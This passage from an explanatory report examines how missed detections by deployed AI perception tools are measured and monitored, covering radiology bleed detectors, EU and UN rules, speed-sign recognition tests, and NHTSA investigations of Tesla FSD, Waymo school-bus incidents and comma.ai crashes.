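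Radiologists then checked 1,726 of the reports, mainly ones where the tool and the models disagreed. They found 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to judge, including some that only noted no change since an earlier scan. Among the reports they could judge, the best model recognised 85% of the reported bleeds but wrongly identified a bleed in 28% of the reports without one. These were mostly difficult cases, so its overall error rates were probably lower. One common mistake was counting scalp swelling or bruising as bleeding inside the skull.

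The radiologists in this study could see the tool's result when they wrote their reports. If a radiologist overlooked a bleed because the tool had not flagged it, the report would match the tool's result, and a comparison of the two would count the scan as correct. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also did not record how many scans the tool failed to process.

In a much larger study, researchers at Baylor College of Medicine and the Radiology Partners Research Institute analysed 332,809 head scans from 37 practices. Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of the scans. According to Flanders and colleagues, the 200 scans that radiologists reviewed all came from this flagged group. The review could therefore measure Aidoc's false alarms but not its misses. Carey, in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, reports that in 3.5% of cases, apparently seven of the 200,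 Aidoc had found a bleed that the radiologists had missed.

Other designs avoid this limit. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, drew a random sample from all urgent head scans that 44 UK hospitals had sent to a remote reading service. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers tools that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, which would leave those X-rays without a later label. It suggests that radiologists could still report a random selection of the X-rays the tool marks as normal, which corresponds to labelling frames that an object detector did not flag.

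### Watching for changes

Hospitals can also track how often the tool and the report disagree. *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, a summary published by Aidoc, describes this for a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. Among 11,999 scans, 1,285 showed clots, and the tool disagreed with the language model's reading of the report on 373. Only the tool was positive in 111 of these, and only the report was positive in the other 262, which are possible misses. The system reports a change when disagreements stay above their normal range for seven days in a row. If the tool began to raise false alarms on another 2% to 3% of clear scans, the system would detect the change within about three weeks.

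A similar rise in misses would be much harder to detect. About 26 scans came in each day, and fewer than three of them showed clots. Three more false alarms per hundred clear scans would add about five disagreements a week, but three more misses per hundred scans with clots would add only one disagreement every twelve days.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor meant to flag a commercial detection tool's errors without waiting for a report. The monitor runs five other models on each scan and counts how many agree with the tool. The published counts for 2,919 scans imply that the tool missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, if "positive" and "negative" refer to the tool's answers. This is the only reading that fits the accuracies the paper gives for negative answers. All five models also missed 117 of those 532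 bleeds, so no rule based on disagreement could have caught them.

In practice, the monitor caught far fewer than the remaining 415, because it warned about a negative answer only if all five models disagreed with it. The accuracy gains Fang and colleagues report correspond to catching about a fifth of the tool's misses. They judged that when 5% or 15% of scans showed a bleed, the benefit of warning about negative answers no longer clearly outweighed the false alarms.

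Much routine monitoring is simpler. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. The Mayo Clinic has a more systematic programme for 17 algorithms it developed itself, most of which outline organs or process images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic's staff track weekly runs, technical failures, changes in the scans and user complaints. For two algorithms, runs fell to zero because changes elsewhere in the hospital's systems had stopped the right images from reaching them. Counting runs reveals such a failure without labels, but it can't measure how often a working detector misses something.

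### What the rules require

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, following a documented plan. It sets no maximum miss rate and no minimum number of images to label. According to the Council of the EU, the 2025 proposal to amend the Act would allow more flexibility by no longer prescribing a harmonised plan.

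The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which lists the monitoring duty as in a grace period. According to a European Parliament summary, the obligations for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products covered by EU sectoral law. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, links the new dates to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that Chapter III classifies as high-risk, so it should in effect bind providers from the same dates.

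Carmakers are largely outside this duty because Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves vehicles mainly to the EU's vehicle-approval law. United Nations rules are more relevant to them. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to have processes for monitoring safety-relevant incidents in use and to report critical ones to the approval authority. These processes could easily fail to record a missed detection that causes no incident.

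ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate, such as when an intact camera and detector fail to recognise a pedestrian. The standard calls for a process to monitor vehicles in the field and reassess the risk when new hazards are found. Manufacturers decide how to look for these hazards, and the standard is binding only if a law or contract requires compliance.

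In the US, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Fang and colleagues describe a proposed FDA approach that would extend the evaluation of AI devices beyond approval to continuous monitoring in use. Incident reports alone are a poor basis for estimating miss rates, because someone first has to notice the miss and connect it to the device. The complaints and crashes that prompt US defect investigations of cars have the same weakness. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes incident reports as probably insufficient for this kind of tool, since hospitals and users report few medical device problems.

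## What is known from vehicles on public roads

No carmaker appears to have published an audit of the detection cameras in its cars, though several hospitals have published audits of their own detection tools. The public learns about missed detections on the road from independent road tests and from the files of safety regulators, who usually open a file after a complaint or a crash.

### Speed signs in production cars

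New cars in the EU have had to include intelligent speed assistance since July 2024, according to IOTA's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* (2026). The system displays the current speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car's speed down. Carmakers may take the limit from a camera that reads signs, from an electronic map, or from both.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the accuracy that a system must reach. Testers drive the car about 400 km on public roads and compute

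correct share = distance driven with the correct limit / total distance

The share must be at least 90% over the whole route and at least 80% each on town streets, country roads and motorways. At least 15% of the distance must be driven in the dark.

In a second test, the testers put up three or more signs that are not in the car's map. The car must show each new limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign. The European Commission requires this only when the sign is undamaged, uncovered and in plain view for at least a second, without blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page from an owner's manual, lists dirty, distant and half-hidden signs and bad weather as reasons the system may fail, so the test mostly avoids the conditions in which misses are most likely. Three signs are also too few to measure a miss rate, since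 a camera that missed one sign in five would pass about half the time.

Measuring accuracy by distance gives little weight to speed limits that apply only over short stretches. Suppose a 400 km route includes 100 km of town streets, and the limit drops near schools on 40 of those streets for 500 metres each. A car that misses all 40 signs but makes no other mistake shows the wrong limit for 20 km. It scores 95% on the whole route and 80% in town, which is enough to pass.

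Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, measured this gap on real roads. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that Thatcham staff drove three cars just over 4,500 miles and checked the speed-limit display whenever the limit changed and also by distance.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
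| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars showed the correct speed limit for more than 90% of the distance. The MG showed the wrong limit for 8.7% of the distance but at 25.7% of the changes in limit, so an error covered, on average, about a third of the typical distance between changes. For the BMW, the figure was about a sixth. Either a later sign corrected the display, or the errors occurred mainly on short stretches.

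These error rates include limits that a car identified wrongly as well as limits it did not identify at all, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, so they are not miss rates. The Tesla had trouble with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map was poorer. All three cars at times displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, such as 15 or 100 mph, which are wrong readings rather than misses. The map can also hide a miss by supplying the right limit when the camera has overlooked the sign. The cameras could therefore miss more or fewer signs than the table suggests. Neither magazine gives the number of limit changes, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

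Autocar reports that Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, is extending its road test from 60 miles to about 1,200 miles in at least three countries. If the speed limit changed every two miles, the longer test would include 600 changes, enough to measure an accuracy near 90% to within about 2.4 percentage points. It would still measure the camera and the map together. Euro NCAP (2025), in a protocol for trucks, describes its speed-assistance test as an independent check on the manufacturer's evidence and not as statistically significant evidence across Europe.

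### Cars that remember a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues used altered signs to try to fool the sign recognition in production cars (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, NDSS 2025). Their attacks worked less often than earlier laboratory results had suggested. They found that these systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory even if the camera then loses it, which is one likely reason for the lower success rate.

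If one detection is enough, a car like this misses a sign only when its detector misses it in every frame of the approach. The per-frame miss rate therefore overstates the share of signs the car misses. An alarm that flags single frames, as the 2019 sign alarm did, would give many warnings about signs the car has already detected.

A car that remembers the signs it detects also remembers false detections. Suppose a detector reports a sign that isn't there in one frame out of 1,000, and a car records 33 frames on each approach. If the errors are independent, the car would remember a false sign on about 3% of approaches. A designer can require several detections before the car stores a sign, but the car will then miss more of the signs that its detector finds only briefly.

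There is no public figure for how often production cars miss a speed sign altogether. The closest is the 0.49% miss rate that Lazar and colleagues at Qualcomm measured, but they used private data and a system with a lidar, which most cars lack.

The European Commission required carmakers to report how much people drive with speed assistance switched on or off, and how often they observe or override the displayed limit, but not how often that limit was wrong. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that drivers switch the system off because it makes too many errors. If so, frequent switching off would be a crude sign of errors, but drivers may also switch it off because they dislike the warnings.

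For at least 14 years after building a car, manufacturers must keep the system as reliable as the road test requires. The European Commission provides for periodic inspections of the warning light and the software, but these don't include another drive past real signs, so a camera that had slowly become worse at finding signs could pass.

The car must also monitor itself and display a failure signal when something covers its sensor, but the rule exempts temporary causes such as sun glare. In the United States, glare is one of the conditions that prompted the most detailed public investigation of a monitor in use.

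### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. As part of that change, it added degradation detection, software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The software monitors viewing conditions and doesn't check for particular missed objects.

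On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes after a car using FSD (Full Self-Driving) had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA finished this first stage on 18 March 2026. Its closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The same day, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. The opening document for that analysis (2026) extends the investigation to 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related.

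In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. A late warning can be useless. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared travels about 110 metres before stopping. The car would cover that distance in 3.6 seconds at its original speed, so a warning about a stationary vehicle would have to come at least that far ahead. If it came only one second ahead, the car would hit the vehicle before the driver began to brake.

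Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the monitor also failed to recognise the conditions or to warn in time. In each crash, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Of the cases on public record, these come closest to a missed detection with no useful warning from the monitor. NHTSA does not separate the vehicles that FSD lost from those it never detected. The difference matters for a remedy because a check that compares successive frames could have flagged only the vehicles that FSD lost.

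Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report to NHTSA on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. Tesla later concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" need not mean "prevented", and Tesla apparently expected no effect in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it had concerns about both the original monitor and the updated one.

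According to NHTSA, Tesla said publicly in April 2025 that another change, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. Even if it does, fog and dust would remain a problem, because they block light before it reaches the camera.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla about the monitor

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covering many of the numbers that researchers report when they test an alarm. For two versions of the monitor, Tesla has to provide the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, the threshold, and the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust. NHTSA could calculate the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate from the four counts, but these would describe its performance on Tesla's test data, which might differ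 from its performance on customers' drives.

NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after the condition first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. Most alarm experiments score each frame as right or wrong and do not measure whether a warning comes early enough.

NHTSA also requires Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and to say whether real problems then went unrecognised more often. Raising a detection threshold would have both effects. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Tesla's reasons are not public. Alarm fatigue can be a reason to soften an alert, but a silent yellow message is also easier to overlook.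 NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

NHTSA has requested material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) speculates that it shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but also reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar because radar adds noise.

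Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on false alarms and "Radar Saves Us". Tesla still had to provide the monitor's counts by the August deadline. As of early December 2026, the engineering analysis appears to still be open, with no recall or published conclusion.

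### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating a different kind of failure in Waymo's driverless taxis, after one in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the taxi passed close to children getting off the bus and then passed the stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus to halt traffic.

Waymo announced a recall that December. It told NHTSA that the cause was how its software avoids blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release had changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. By this account, the car had detected the bus but responded to it wrongly.

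Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case of a car passing a school bus with its arm out on 22 September 2025, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Waymo could search its records for these events, but the search might have found nothing if the cars had never detected the buses. The company would then have had to rely more on reports from police, schools and other outsiders.

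Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts. The incidents continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as having identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo says it completed the fix.

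Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is consistent with the later incidents, which may have happened mainly between November and March or may not all have led to citations. A citation requires someone to record the incident and the police to act on it.

The fix did not end the incidents, and most of them came after it, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the following 50. Most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly average would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2. NHTSA has not made the total public, so outsiders can't calculate the real change. School holidays and changes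 in fleet size would also complicate the comparison.

A later case shows how hard it can be to assign fault. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The taxi sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

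The taxi had therefore stopped and asked for help, one of the responses designers plan for an alarm, but it received a wrong answer. A worker who sees only what the car transmits may not have a clear view of the lights, and the public account does not show what this worker could see. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the recalled defect as passing a school bus after initially slowing or stopping. A car that slows for a bus has probably detected it, but its detector may still have missed the stop arm or the flashing lights. It is therefore unclear whether any of the incidents involved a missed detection, and NHTSA has not yet explained those that occurred after the fix.

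### Two newer cases

The investigation of comma.ai is more relevant to missed objects. The company sells a device that owners install in an ordinary car to add driver assistance, using open-source software called openpilot. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 30,000 devices on 21 September 2026. In five crashes, cars with the device hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Three people died and 11 were injured.

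NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles, which leaves open whether the software missed them or detected them and failed to brake. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, but apparently not yet in all five. In its report on a fatal crash in Louisiana, in which a car hit a stopped emergency vehicle, comma.ai indicated that the device appeared to be running a third party's software. If so, an investigator would have to examine that version before drawing conclusions about comma.ai's own.

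The other case, recorded in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), is a petition to investigate about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis for speeding in school zones. The agency opened a review on 9 October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition. The file lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. A robotaxi might speed in a school zone because it missed a sign, because its map was out of date, or because it did not determine that the lower limit applied at that hour. A video taken from outside or from the back seat would look much the same in each case.

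### What incident reports can and cannot show

Incident reports are good evidence that a kind of failure happens on real roads, and they can reveal failures that no benchmark includes, such as the wrong answer from Waymo's remote worker. They can also show that a fix has fallen short, since a single well-documented failure after the fix is enough to show this.

Crash records can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because they include failures but not the occasions on which the system worked. Suppose a monitor should have warned drivers on 10,000 occasions and failed on 900 of them, a recall of 91%. If one failure in 100 ended in a crash, the records would contain nine crashes. They would also contain nine if the monitor had failed only 90 times, a recall of 99.1%, and one failure in ten had ended in a crash. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles its cars drive each month in each driving mode,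 which would give crashes per mile. To calculate the monitor's recall on the road, NHTSA would also need to know how often the cameras were impaired.

The count of failures is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes may be missing from its automatic records. Reports also depend on how violations are recorded. Schools in Austin documented 19 Waymo violations and those in Atlanta six, according to Claims Journal. The Austin bus that Waymo's taxi passed in January had cameras that record such violations, and if Atlanta had fewer of these cameras, that could explain part of the difference.

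Finding the cause of a crash requires records from inside the car. The table lists what an investigator would look for if a car with driver assistance hit a stopped vehicle that was visible in the car's camera images.

| What failed | What the car's records would show |
|---|---|
| Detector | No box on the vehicle in any frame |
| Tracking | Boxes on the vehicle, but no lasting entry in the list of objects |
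| Planning | The vehicle in the list, but a planned path that runs into it |
| Monitor | Images too poor for the detector, but no warning or a late one |
| Driver | A warning in good time, but no reaction |

More than one row can apply to the same crash. For example, the detector may miss a stopped car hidden by dust, the monitor may fail to warn the driver, and the driver may be looking at a phone.

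NHTSA has asked Tesla for most of these records for each crash: video with and without the software's annotations, reconstructions of what the driver's display showed, the planned path, and the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. The records could show which of the nine crashes began with a missed detection. But Tesla can ask NHTSA to treat its answers as confidential, so the agency may learn the monitor's error counts without the public seeing them.
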